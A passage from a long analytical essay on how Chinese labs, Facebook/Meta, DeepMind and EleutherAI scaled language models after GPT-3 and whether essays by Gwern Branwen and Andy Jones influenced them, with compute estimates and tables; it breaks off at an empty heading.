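FastMoE's published tests were small. With eight GPUs, each in a separate machine, the software reached 25 trillion operations a second in total. Two GPUs together did only half as much work as one GPU alone, because they spent so long exchanging tokens. The team also trained a GPT-style model with 96 experts in each layer. *DeepSpeed-MoE*, which presents a rival system, noted in January 2022 that results from large-scale training with FastMoE were not yet available, seven months after BAAI had announced its 1.75-trillion-parameter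 model.

#### What nobody could check

At its 2021 conference, BAAI claimed that Wu Dao 2.0 had set records on nine international benchmarks, in tasks such as labelling images and few-shot language learning. It compared its models with GPT-3, Microsoft's Turing-NLG and several image systems from OpenAI and Google. English-language news reports described Wu Dao 2.0 as a single, enormous model with abilities ranging from writing to predicting how proteins fold.

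Ding and Xiao considered Wu Dao overhyped. Its abilities belonged to several separate models, and differences in prompting made some of the comparisons with GPT-3 unreliable. Most importantly, no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. An outsider would need its active parameter count and number of training tokens to calculate its compute, and its test scores to judge whether the extra experts improved performance. *CPM-2* (2021) describes the release's main language model, but even the sparse version of that model has only about a ninth as many parameters.

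Wu Dao 2.0 had about a tenth more parameters than Google had announced for Switch Transformer in January. Switch had taken little compute to train, so BAAI could have beaten its record with little compute too. BAAI may have chosen the size to set a record, but there is no evidence that this was the reason.

BAAI let researchers download CPM and FastMoE, released a large collection of cleaned Chinese text, and offered access to some Wu Dao models through an online platform. These were probably more useful to other Chinese labs than the giant model.

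### Yuan, M6 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Three other companies built very large models in 2021. In October the server maker Inspur presented Yuan 1.0, a dense model with 245 billion parameters. Its researchers reported 4,095 petaflop/s-days of training compute, about 12 percent more than GPT-3's, a comparison they made themselves. Alibaba expanded its sparse model M6, whose first version it built with Tsinghua, from 100 billion parameters in March to 10 trillion in October. Ding and Xiao put the compute for the 10-trillion-parameter version at less than 2 percent of GPT-3's. In December Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory presented ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters. Ding and Xiao's text puts its compute almost exactly level with GPT-3's, but their table puts it at about 13 percent of GPT-3's.

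If Inspur's figure is right, a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's 2020 spending on compute within 17 months of the GPT-3 paper. PanGu-α and Wu Dao were far better known but are weaker evidence of how quickly Chinese labs caught up.

### What set the projects off

These researchers copied GPT-3 partly because OpenAI kept it closed. Zhang and colleagues mentioned GPT-3 in the second sentence of the CPM abstract. Zeng and colleagues called it revolutionary for practical applications because it reduced the need to label examples and retrain a model for every new task. They noted that it was available only through OpenAI's limited online service and worked mainly in English, and they offered PanGu-α as a way to promote research on Chinese.

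The timing agrees with this account. CPM is the earliest of these models whose starting date can be estimated, and its training ended six months after the GPT-3 paper. *Import AI 247* (Clark, 2021) began its item on PanGu-α with "Finally, China trains its own GPT3", so at least one close observer had been expecting such a model.

In 2019, before GPT-3, Baidu and Huawei both published language models in the style of Google's BERT, and several members of Huawei's team also worked on PanGu-α. Zhang and colleagues said that the size of earlier Chinese models had limited what those models could do. These groups were already working on language models, so GPT-3 explains only why they suddenly wanted much larger ones.

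OpenAI did not offer its service in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this caused anxiety there about missing the new technology. In a 2021 video, a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He compared developing large models to "an arms race in AI" and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own. Wu Dao was well under way by then, so his remarks are better evidence of how BAAI justified the project than of why it began. But the CPM team had already complained in December 2020 that GPT-3's parameters were closed.

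This complicates the worry on LessWrong about information hazards. OpenAI had already shown publicly what GPT-3 could do, but kept it from people in China who wanted to use it. People who can use a foreign model have less reason to build a copy. Open access to GPT-3 would probably not have stopped BAAI from building its own model, since its expert wanted China to lead, but it would have removed one of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues gave.

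The companies also had products to sell. PCNL stresses on its page that PanGu-α was trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software. Huawei's cloud division soon offered a Pangu service built on the company's own chips, according to AI Business' *Huawei has created the world's largest Chinese language model*. A model larger than GPT-3 was a good advertisement for these chips whether or not it was well trained. VentureBeat quoted Guy Van den Broeck, a UCLA computer scientist, who had compared such projects to an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper, which he said takes money and real engineering but brings no scientific advance.

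There is no sign that Branwen or Jones influenced this work. The PanGu-α paper lists 42 references, including OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and Google's work on sparse models, but nothing by either man. Researchers don't always cite what they read online, so the two may still have had some influence. But the PanGu-α and FastMoE teams could have found everything they said about the value of scaling in papers from OpenAI and Google.

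### Branwen on China

In 2020 Branwen treated China as an unknown, which was reasonable. Even in December, the largest Chinese language model the CPM team knew of was its own, and GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters. Chinese firms and the state could clearly afford larger models, but nobody outside could tell whether they would try to build them.

His opinion was firmer by May 2022, when he called China "overrated probably" in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and wrote that samples from Pangu, Wu Dao and the image generator CogView2 had generally been "underwhelming". He suspected that much of the Chinese work on sparse models was worthless, though he admitted that the language barrier and commercial secrecy made it hard to tell. He also worried that Chinese research was becoming secret in an arms race, but thought this might not matter because Xi Jinping was damaging the country's technology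 industry.

Judging the models by their samples was reasonable, because the teams had published few scores for their largest ones. His verdict also agrees with the compute figures. PanGu-α was trained on so little text that its samples would probably have been disappointing regardless of Xi's policies.

Undertraining is easier to fix than a lack of talent or hardware, though. By 3 July 2022, only weeks after Branwen's essay, Tsinghua researchers had trained a dense model with 130 billion parameters on more than 400 billion tokens of Chinese and English. That takes about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3. According to Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, the model slightly outscored GPT-3 on the MMLU exams and beat it by 5 percent at guessing the last word of a passage. It was 24 percent better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan on seven Chinese tests, despite having half as many parameters. The developers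 made these measurements themselves, but they also released the model for others to test. BAAI took part in the project, and the model grew out of Wu Dao's GLM.

Huawei's researchers also trained their next model on much more text. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters, initialized with parameters from PanGu-α. They trained it on 329 billion tokens, about eight times as many as they had probably used for the largest PanGu-α model. In June 2025 the technology writer Tony Peng reported that Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on more than 6,000 of its Ascend chips.

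In 2026, Chinese labs make many of the strongest models that anyone can download, including later versions of GLM, while the leading closed models are American.

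## Facebook, a lab with the means that moved later

Facebook began training a model as large as GPT-3 on 5 November 2021, seventeen months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind had started on Gopher within six months of GPT-3's publication. Jones had predicted that GPT-3 would push companies including Facebook into projects a hundred times larger, and Facebook had plenty of money, language researchers and chips. The company, renamed Meta in October 2021, later said that a cluster it designed in 2017 had 22,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. GPT-3's 405 GPU-years of training would have occupied the whole cluster for about a week.

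Facebook was already building fairly large models before GPT-3, but its results gave it some reason to doubt that size was what mattered.

### BlenderBot against Meena

In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, Facebook released a chatbot called BlenderBot. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, described versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The largest had more than three times as many parameters as Google's Meena. The team trained it on Reddit comments for 200,000 steps of about 500,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens:

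6 × (9.4 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) = 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 2 percent of GPT-3's compute and only a twentieth of Meena's.

The team then fine-tuned BlenderBot on smaller sets of conversations in which crowd workers had displayed personality, knowledge or empathy. It also made the program write replies of at least 20 tokens, because short ones seemed dull. To compare BlenderBot with Meena, crowd workers read a conversation with each and chose which they would rather talk to at length, and which sounded more human. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that BlenderBot won:

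| Version of BlenderBot | Better to talk to | More human |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% |
| 2.7 billion, without fine-tuning | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion, without the minimum length | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion | 67% | 66% |

The 2.7-billion-parameter version used about a seventieth of Meena's compute and won three quarters of the comparisons on the first question. Without the minimum length, it only tied. The 9.4-billion-parameter version predicted text better, but workers who compared the two versions directly preferred talking to the smaller one 56 percent of the time. This differed from the result of Google's team, which had found that conversation improved almost linearly with prediction.

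The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Meena. Facebook had to use the conversations Google had published, in which Google's own employees knew which program they were talking to. Roller and colleagues also distrusted their own good scores, since the conversations were short and rarely went into depth. BlenderBot repeated itself and sometimes contradicted itself. When the researchers tried it on Meena's joke about horses, hay and Harvard, it claimed to understand but clearly didn't.

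The team accepted that larger models trained on more text gave better results, and they cited OpenAI's scaling laws when their larger model learned in fewer steps. But they had just greatly improved a chatbot by training it on better-chosen conversations and forcing it to write longer replies. Someone in that position in May 2020 could reasonably have thought that using fifty times more compute was a clumsy way to make further progress.

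### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and was the company's chief AI scientist, went further. After a start-up's disappointing trial of GPT-3 in medicine, he wrote in an October 2020 Facebook post that some people had completely unrealistic expectations of large language models. He thought GPT-3's only knowledge of how the world works came from the statistics of text, and that this knowledge was shallow and cut off from reality. He also thought systems that stored knowledge more explicitly were better at answering questions, and that systems trained to interact with people, as BlenderBot was, were better at conversation.

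He compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes. The planes might break altitude records, but getting to the moon takes a different approach.

LeCun accepted learning by prediction. He had long described intelligence as a cake, in which unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled) is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and learning from rewards is the cherry. GPT-3 learned mostly in the first way, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* Branwen used LeCun's image to suggest that the cake was finally rising. LeCun and Branwen disagreed about what a machine should learn to predict. LeCun wanted it to learn how the physical world behaves, for instance from video, and he didn't believe text contained enough information about that.

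LeCun also doubted that bigger language models were worth training for their own sake, which his aeroplane comparison had left open, since altitude records may be worth having. He called GPT-3 entertaining and perhaps mildly useful for creative work, which is a poor reason to spend millions of dollars on another such model.

He still holds the main view. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on models of the physical world, and in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His practical complaints now look wrong, because language models answer questions and hold conversations well enough for companies to sell them for both. The larger claim is harder to settle because developers now train the leading systems with rewards and on images as well as text, so their success doesn't show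 what scaling up text prediction alone would have done.

It's also unclear how much his opinion affected Facebook's spending. He had handed over the day-to-day running of the lab in 2018, so he was an influential sceptic but didn't approve the budgets.

### Trillion-parameter models on a small budget

Facebook's researchers spent part of 2021 on sparse mixture-of-experts models like Google's. Two of BlenderBot's makers, Stephen Roller and Jason Weston, worked on *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), whose first reference is to OpenAI's scaling laws. In December, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021). They trained six dense models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and four sparse ones with between 15 billion and 1.1 trillion. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens,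 the same number as GPT-3.

To measure how much compute sparsity saved, Facebook's researchers estimated how much a sparse model would need to match a dense model's score. If the dense model had taken 20 units of compute and a sparse one would need 5, the saving was fourfold. On text like the training data, the saving was 8- to 16-fold. On text from unfamiliar sources, it fell from about fourfold for small dense models to twofold for the largest.

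Artetxe and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, which Google hadn't tried with GShard or Switch Transformer. They used three tasks: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a story, and answering elementary science questions. These are the average scores:

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6.7 billion parameters | 4% | 65.7 | 69.3 |
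| Sparse, 1.1 trillion | 5% | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dense, 13 billion | 8% | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 100% | 70.3 | 76.9 |

Without examples, the sparse model nearly matched the 13-billion-parameter dense model with less compute. But examples raised its score by only 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 for that dense model and 6.6 for GPT-3. This modestly supports Branwen's doubts about sparse models, though the comparison covers only three tasks and the sparse model still beat the dense model closest to it in compute. Fine-tuning was a worse problem. It lowered the 207-billion-parameter sparse model's score from 70.5 to 42.2 on a test of guessing what happens next.

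The ten finished models together took about 21 percent of GPT-3's compute, counting both the same way. By late 2021, Facebook could train a model with a trillion parameters, and its researchers called scaling up "a reliable way to improve LM accuracy". They wanted to do it with less compute, partly because of the environmental impact and partly because most researchers couldn't afford more. But a month before they published, some of the same people had begun training a model as large as GPT-3.

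### OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented OPT-175B in May 2022. The model has as many parameters as GPT-3 and mostly follows its published design. The training text included news articles up to 28 September 2021. According to Lockwood's page *OPT-175B*, training ran in Microsoft's cloud from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which was 100 days after the last news article.

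Meta trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. To fit it on them, Meta combined the method of splitting layers from Nvidia's Megatron-LM with its own version of Microsoft's ZeRO, so much of the hard engineering was already public. The run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, the same as GPT-3, or 4.3 × 10²³ counting recomputed intermediate results. At the top speed that Zhang and colleagues reported, 147 trillion operations a second per GPU, the larger amount would have taken 34 days, but the run took 63.

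#### What went wrong

Broken hardware caused much of the delay. Over the two months, engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team estimated that the system restarted itself more than 70 times. They replaced over 100 servers, though the run used only 124 eight-GPU servers at a time. After each manual stop, they ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

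The other recurring problem was that the loss would suddenly climb instead of falling. OPT's parameters were 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small gradients, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor and shrank the factor whenever the gradients grew too big to store. When training went wrong, this factor tended to fall to zero while the values in the network's last layer rose sharply. The engineers would restart from a copy saved before the trouble, with a lower learning rate. They once replaced the Adam training algorithm with a simpler one, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

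Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook, which is rare. Papers on large models usually describe the settings that worked and leave out the overnight cluster restarts. Copying GPT-3 was tedious and needed skilled people on call, although Meta's team did it in nine weeks. The logbook is therefore a useful corrective to Branwen's remark that rivals could copy OpenAI fairly easily, though he also warned about the amount of tweaking involved.

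Zhang and colleagues estimated that the whole project took roughly twice the resources of the final training run, once they included tests, smaller models and downtime. Meta AI warned in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that in some projects experimentation can take ten times the resources of the final run.

#### Why Meta built it

When the prompt contained no examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on 3. It was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, probably because so much of its training text came from unmoderated Reddit discussions. Its makers thought it was too early to use it commercially.

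Meta's researchers wanted to give others a model to study rather than to beat GPT-3. They wrote that only a few rich labs had full access to models of this size, which kept everyone else from studying why the models worked or how to reduce their bias and toxicity. Meta therefore let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest to researchers on request, for non-commercial use. Sharing the model would also save others the energy of training their own. CPM's Chinese developers had also cited the lack of access to GPT-3 as a reason for building their own model.

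Because Meta copied GPT-3 so closely, OPT was larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied it should be. Those results, published in March 2022 between the end of OPT's training and its release, implied that a model with about 51 billion parameters would have been the best use of the same compute. Meta's next major language model, LLaMA, was closer to the ratio of parameters to training data that Chinchilla supported. Its largest version, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 times GPT-3's compute. Judged by what Meta did next, OPT looks like the start of a commitment to scaling, though LLaMA came out after ChatGPT had given technology companies a reason to hurry.

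### Did Facebook need persuading?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen dismissed Facebook's lab as "irrelevant and uninterested", though his LessWrong comment had listed it among the usual suspects. "Irrelevant" was nearly right in terms of compute, since neither BlenderBot nor any model in the sparse comparison used a tenth as much as GPT-3. "Uninterested" is too strong, since the lab had built a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters, but its researchers apparently weren't very curious about what models could do through size alone.

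By 2022 Facebook's lab puzzled Branwen. Its researchers weren't stupid, Facebook kept buying GPUs, and the lab's most interesting work, on audio and video, relied heavily on scale, yet LeCun was still scoffing at scaling. Branwen concluded that the lab was adopting scaling reluctantly, because it could no longer get publishable results any other way, and that staff who believed in scaling probably felt discouraged from saying so.

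OPT fits the first half of this fairly well. A lab with its own theory of where scaling led would hardly have presented its largest model as a replica for others to study. The second half is guesswork. Zhang and colleagues thank 13 people by name for supporting the project inside the company, including Joelle Pineau, one of the lab's leaders. LeCun isn't among them, but someone with authority had clearly approved the project.

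Of the Western labs considered so far, Facebook comes closest to what the LessWrong commenters feared, a capable company that wasn't yet convinced of scaling. If its managers had wanted a model like GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, they could probably have had it by early 2021, though older chips and less mature software might have made the work harder. Persuading them might therefore have brought another competitor into the race about a year sooner.

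It's much less clear that an essay could have persuaded Facebook. Its researchers had known about the scaling laws since at least April 2020. LeCun had looked at GPT-3 itself and was unimpressed, and it's hard to see what a blog post about it would have added. When Meta's researchers explained why they had built a copy of GPT-3, they pointed to the large models that other labs had trained and wouldn't share.

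## Whether essays or GPT-3 itself changed what the labs did

The LessWrong reader who worried about Branwen's comment thought it might persuade other groups to compete with OpenAI. For an essay to have done that kind of harm, four things had to happen:

1. A lab with enough money and chips underrated scaling.
2. The people who set its budget read the essay, or heard its argument from someone who had.
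3. They started or enlarged a project because of it.
4. They did so sooner than they would have anyway, once OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and begun letting outsiders try the model in June.

If any of these four steps failed, the essay made no difference. Even if each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Facebook shows that a rich lab could underrate scaling, so the remaining questions are who read the essays and what they did next.

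### Who read the essays

Jones's argument soon spread from LessWrong to Slashdot, which carried the opening of *Are we in an AI overhang?* on 28 July 2020. The excerpt included his line that executives only had to stop treating language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research". Readers left 85 comments, most of them sceptical. One called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct with a vast amount of processing power behind it, and another expected the usual collapse after AI hype. A few were more impressed, including one who compared GPT-3 to the arrival of the Netscape browser and another who wanted something like it to route support requests at work. Branwen complained in the comments that the informed commenters had left the site long ago.

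So Jones's post reached technically minded strangers within days, but none of this shows that anyone who set a budget at Google or Facebook saw it. Slashdot reprinted only Jones's text and left out Branwen's comment about Google Brain and DeepMind, which had prompted the warning.

Branwen's essay probably found more readers inside the labs over time. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Gwern*, introduced him as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". But Patel was introducing a guest, and he didn't name any of these people or any decision they had made. Branwen claimed less for himself. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, his annotated copy of the interview, he explained that he had partly wanted to get his "small part of the story on the record". He told Patel that he wrote the essay because he was angry that people on Twitter were dismissing GPT-3.

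Branwen says he came across the idea in the mid-2000s, when he read the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once computers were powerful enough, the right algorithms would follow. He thought this was magical thinking. But he also followed the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and was then extrapolating the same trends to human-level AI by about 2030. Branwen gradually changed his mind as neural networks kept improving.

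Branwen's essay was therefore probably not news to DeepMind, because Legg, who co-founded the lab and had worked there for a decade, had helped teach Branwen about scaling. But Legg was not the only person who mattered there, and Branwen admitted in July 2020 that he wasn't sure what Legg thought by then.

### What the silence shows

Nobody at Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or Facebook appears to have said publicly that either essay changed a decision, or to have denied it. When insiders explained what their labs did, they gave other reasons. Luan blamed Google's market in chips, Dean blamed its scattered projects, and Brin blamed its fear of embarrassment. Hassabis said he had misjudged how much a machine could learn from text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dated an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).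 GPT-3 came out in 2020, but Sutskever helped build it, so he is not a neutral judge.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely people would be to speak up. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance that an essay tipped a decision at a big lab, and thinks there was an even chance that an insider would have said so by 2026 if it had. After hearing nothing, the estimate should fall to

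(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. If insiders had only a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it, the estimate falls only to 18 percent. These starting numbers are made up, but they show that silence is weak evidence when people rarely credit blog posts.

Labs probably rarely acknowledge an essay's influence. Branwen told Patel that research papers give a pleasant story about how somebody made a discovery, which is seldom how it happened. An executive has even less reason to credit a pseudonymous writer for a billion-dollar strategy. People may also not notice that an essay influenced them. A researcher who had read one might have argued a little harder for a larger training run, or taken a job at a lab that believed in scaling, and forgotten why. The lack of public credit is therefore very weak evidence against such influence.

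If a manager had read an essay and ordered a giant model, someone would probably have said so publicly by now. The lack of such an account is weaker evidence against less dramatic kinds of influence.

### What GPT-3 did inside DeepMind and Google

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines how other developers came to build models similar to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began work on larger language models soon after he arrived. The people who later worked on Gopher wanted such models for safety research. Irving also said that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push".

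This insider's account, which the Gopher paper lacks, fits the dates. DeepMind had a group scaling up language models months before GPT-3, and the lab gave it more support afterwards. DeepMind had also hired someone from OpenAI, who could explain in person what his old colleagues believed. The account suggests that ideas about scaling were more likely to reach the lab through him than through any essay.

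An unnamed researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety lab told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year early. The researcher said other groups were already training bigger models every few months, but not everyone could see that size was the main ingredient. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of the speedup came from the paper, how much from inside knowledge and how much from the excitement that followed.

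In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that when the GPT-3 paper came out, people at first scoffed at spending so much to raise test scores moderately. According to Cottier, interest rose sharply only when people began posting on Twitter what they had done with OpenAI's public interface. By the time Jones and Branwen wrote their arguments in late July, anyone who followed AI could see examples.

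The essays were a small part of that excitement, and nobody can separate their effect from it exactly. Even if they had accounted for a twentieth of a six-month speed-up, they would have brought the labs' work forward by about nine days.

But one of the project's findings supports the worry. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had been held back by a lack of insight into how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with scale. They already had the chips and the engineers. If a lab lacks only an insight, spreading it can turn that lab into a competitor. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities above free computing power and open-source software as a cause of the models that followed.

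The engineering details, by contrast, would have helped a large company very little. *Publication decisions for large language models*, from the same project, estimates that publishing GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta only two weeks on its copy, OPT-175B, and saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group, two months. Branwen and Jones published no code, so they could have given the big labs only motivation, which the labs could by then get from GPT-3.

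### EleutherAI's argument

EleutherAI faced a more serious version of the same objection, because it planned to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) credits to co-founder Connor Leahy, answered that OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing its paper, which showed how simple such a model was. "The only secret was that it was possible," he wrote. Wiener had said nearly the same thing about the atomic bomb.

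He thought any well-funded organisation could now follow by spending more money, and OpenAI itself expected a lead of six months at best. He had already said something similar in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, where he called cheap machine-written text part of an inevitable trend. In his view, releasing a model would mainly help people who couldn't afford one, including academics who wanted to study its dangers.

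If the big labs learned nothing from the release of a working model, they would have learned nothing from an essay either. But the argument has weak points. The 99 percent figure is rhetorical, and a group that wants to release a model has an obvious interest in believing that release is harmless. To show that others were acquiring the technology, EleutherAI listed Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, Wu Dao 2.0 and a Korean model called HyperCLOVA. Nvidia and Microsoft had built the first two before GPT-3 came out. Switch Transformer and PanGu-α took far less compute than GPT-3, and nobody outside Beijing knows how much Wu Dao 2.0 took.

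Leahy was right that rich organisations needed no help, although most of his examples didn't show it. The best example, DeepMind's Gopher, was missing because DeepMind hadn't announced it. It was already finished and had used about one and a half times GPT-3's compute.

He was too confident about everybody else when he argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. EleutherAI's volunteers got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, and they managed that because CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent them the hardware for free. Unlike a laboratory with a large budget, a poorer group needed someone to pay for the computing as well as the knowledge that scaling worked.

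In making this argument, EleutherAI also concedes to people who worry about dangerous information that the GPT-3 paper did harm by revealing what was possible. By this reasoning, OpenAI gave away a secret worth keeping, though only after keeping it for a while. A senior member of the company told the researcher Toby Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months and had waited nervously, because it would have been damaging if another group had published first.

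### Would others have scaled without OpenAI?

In August 2020 Adam Shimi, a LessWrong writer, asked whether OpenAI was making AI more dangerous by scaling so quickly. He took Branwen's comment at face value and reasoned that if nobody else with the money was interested, much larger models would probably not have appeared for years without OpenAI.

Someone objected that the other companies didn't need a theory of intelligence to build bigger models. They could see that bigger ones worked better, and a few million dollars was easy to justify. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mostly to test its software. The objector thought OpenAI could move faster because it believed in scale, but that the others would catch up one paper at a time, making a difference of "at best a handful of years".

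Branwen replied on 22 August that a handful of years decides who gets there first. He offered a rule for when someone will try a brute-force approach. He wrote the inequality the wrong way round and a reader corrected him, so the rule should be

resources × fanaticism > k

where k is some fixed threshold. A group with a tenth of the money needs ten times the conviction. His example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning in 2012. Many companies could have built something like it years earlier, but in his telling nobody was fanatical enough to try until the computing cost only about $1,000.

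The rule is a metaphor, since nobody can measure fanaticism, but it's useful for thinking about the effect of essays. The best case for the original warning is that Google and Facebook had enormous resources, so a small increase in conviction might have been enough to carry them over the threshold. The critic reasonably answered that people find it hard to be fanatical before there are results. AlexNet's makers had few results to point to, but by 2020 neural networks were succeeding widely. GPT-3 was then far more convincing than anything an outsider could write.

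Cottier's later estimates of the delay support the critic, since six months or a year is much less than "years". But those estimates cover only GPT-3's effect. Without OpenAI, there would also have been no scaling laws in January 2020, no GPT-2 for Nvidia to copy, and no Irving moving from OpenAI to DeepMind, so removing the whole company would probably have delayed the field more than removing one model.

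### Was GPT-3 ahead of its time?

If GPT-3 was only slightly ahead of an existing trend, other labs would soon have built something similar without being told. Cottier estimated how early it was in three ways:

| Method | When people would have expected GPT-3 | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in compute for typical AI systems | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually expensive systems | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
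| The unnamed researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The methods behind the average give very different results. GPT-3 was two years early compared with a typical system, but almost on time compared with other high-compute systems. Google's Meena, published four months before GPT-3, had already used more than a third as much compute.

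In November 2021 people argued over the same question on LessWrong. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expects AI to improve along fairly smooth trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects more sudden jumps. Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Another commenter supported him with a graph of how well successive models predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead by that measure, which the commenter didn't find very impressive. The commenter suggested that perhaps OpenAI had just been good at marketing.

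Branwen answered that the marketing had consisted of posting a paper, without even a tweet. His more important objection was that the graph measured prediction in bits per character, where lower is better, and one can't tell from the scores why a model becomes useful at 0.80 bits when it's largely useless at 0.90. He imagined asking a forecaster who trusts such graphs when a model would learn from a few examples, what it would be able to do next, or how much money it would earn. The forecaster could answer only that the line would keep going down.

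The commenter withdrew the word "marketing" but defended the graph. The commenter argued that if abilities jump while prediction improves smoothly, Branwen should be able to name a measurable ability and predict a jump in it. In Google's results with Meena, the commenter pointed out, people's ratings of its conversation had risen in almost a straight line as prediction improved. The commenter also found it suspicious that everything said to jump was hard to measure. Branwen asked the commenter to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at about GPT-3's size. The commenter couldn't, but thought that was a much more specific question than whether GPT-3 had broken the trend.

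A month later, DeepMind announced Gopher, which was a better example for Branwen than any he had used. Reading comprehension can be measured, and Gopher's scores could hardly have been predicted from those of DeepMind's smaller models, though nobody can say whether the rise was sudden.

A model's abilities matter more to the labs' decisions than how well it predicts text, because managers fund models for what they can do. The scaling laws published in January 2020 predicted that the loss would keep falling, but only GPT-3 showed what abilities a lower loss would bring. This explains why GPT-3 surprised so many people even though its loss was roughly on trend. An essay could point out the surprise but couldn't add to the evidence.

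### Jones's hundredfold prediction

Jones reassessed his post in April 2021, nine months after publishing it, when a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that progress had been much slower than he had feared, called the post "shrill", and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely.

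By compute, the models compare with his prediction like this. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, so that figure is Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Months after Jones's post | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 14 | 2.7 |
| Gopher | 16 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 32 | About 63 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 48 | 120 |

The hundredfold target is 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably fell short of it. GPT-4 also came from OpenAI, not from a rival responding to GPT-3. Meta had exceeded the target by July 2024, when it released a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That was four years after Jones wrote that such projects were months away. If the 18 months began with his post, they ended in January 2022, and the tenfold target was missed too. PaLM came close, but Google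 announced it about two months too late.

Jones looks slightly better if models are compared by parameter count. Within 15 months, Alibaba's largest sparse model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3. But it took less than 2 percent of GPT-3's compute, and Jones had been writing about billion-dollar budgets.

He explained the mistake by saying he had assumed most people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he did. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people who already cared about the subject. He still thought companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he wasn't unhappy about this.

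### Branwen's changes of mind

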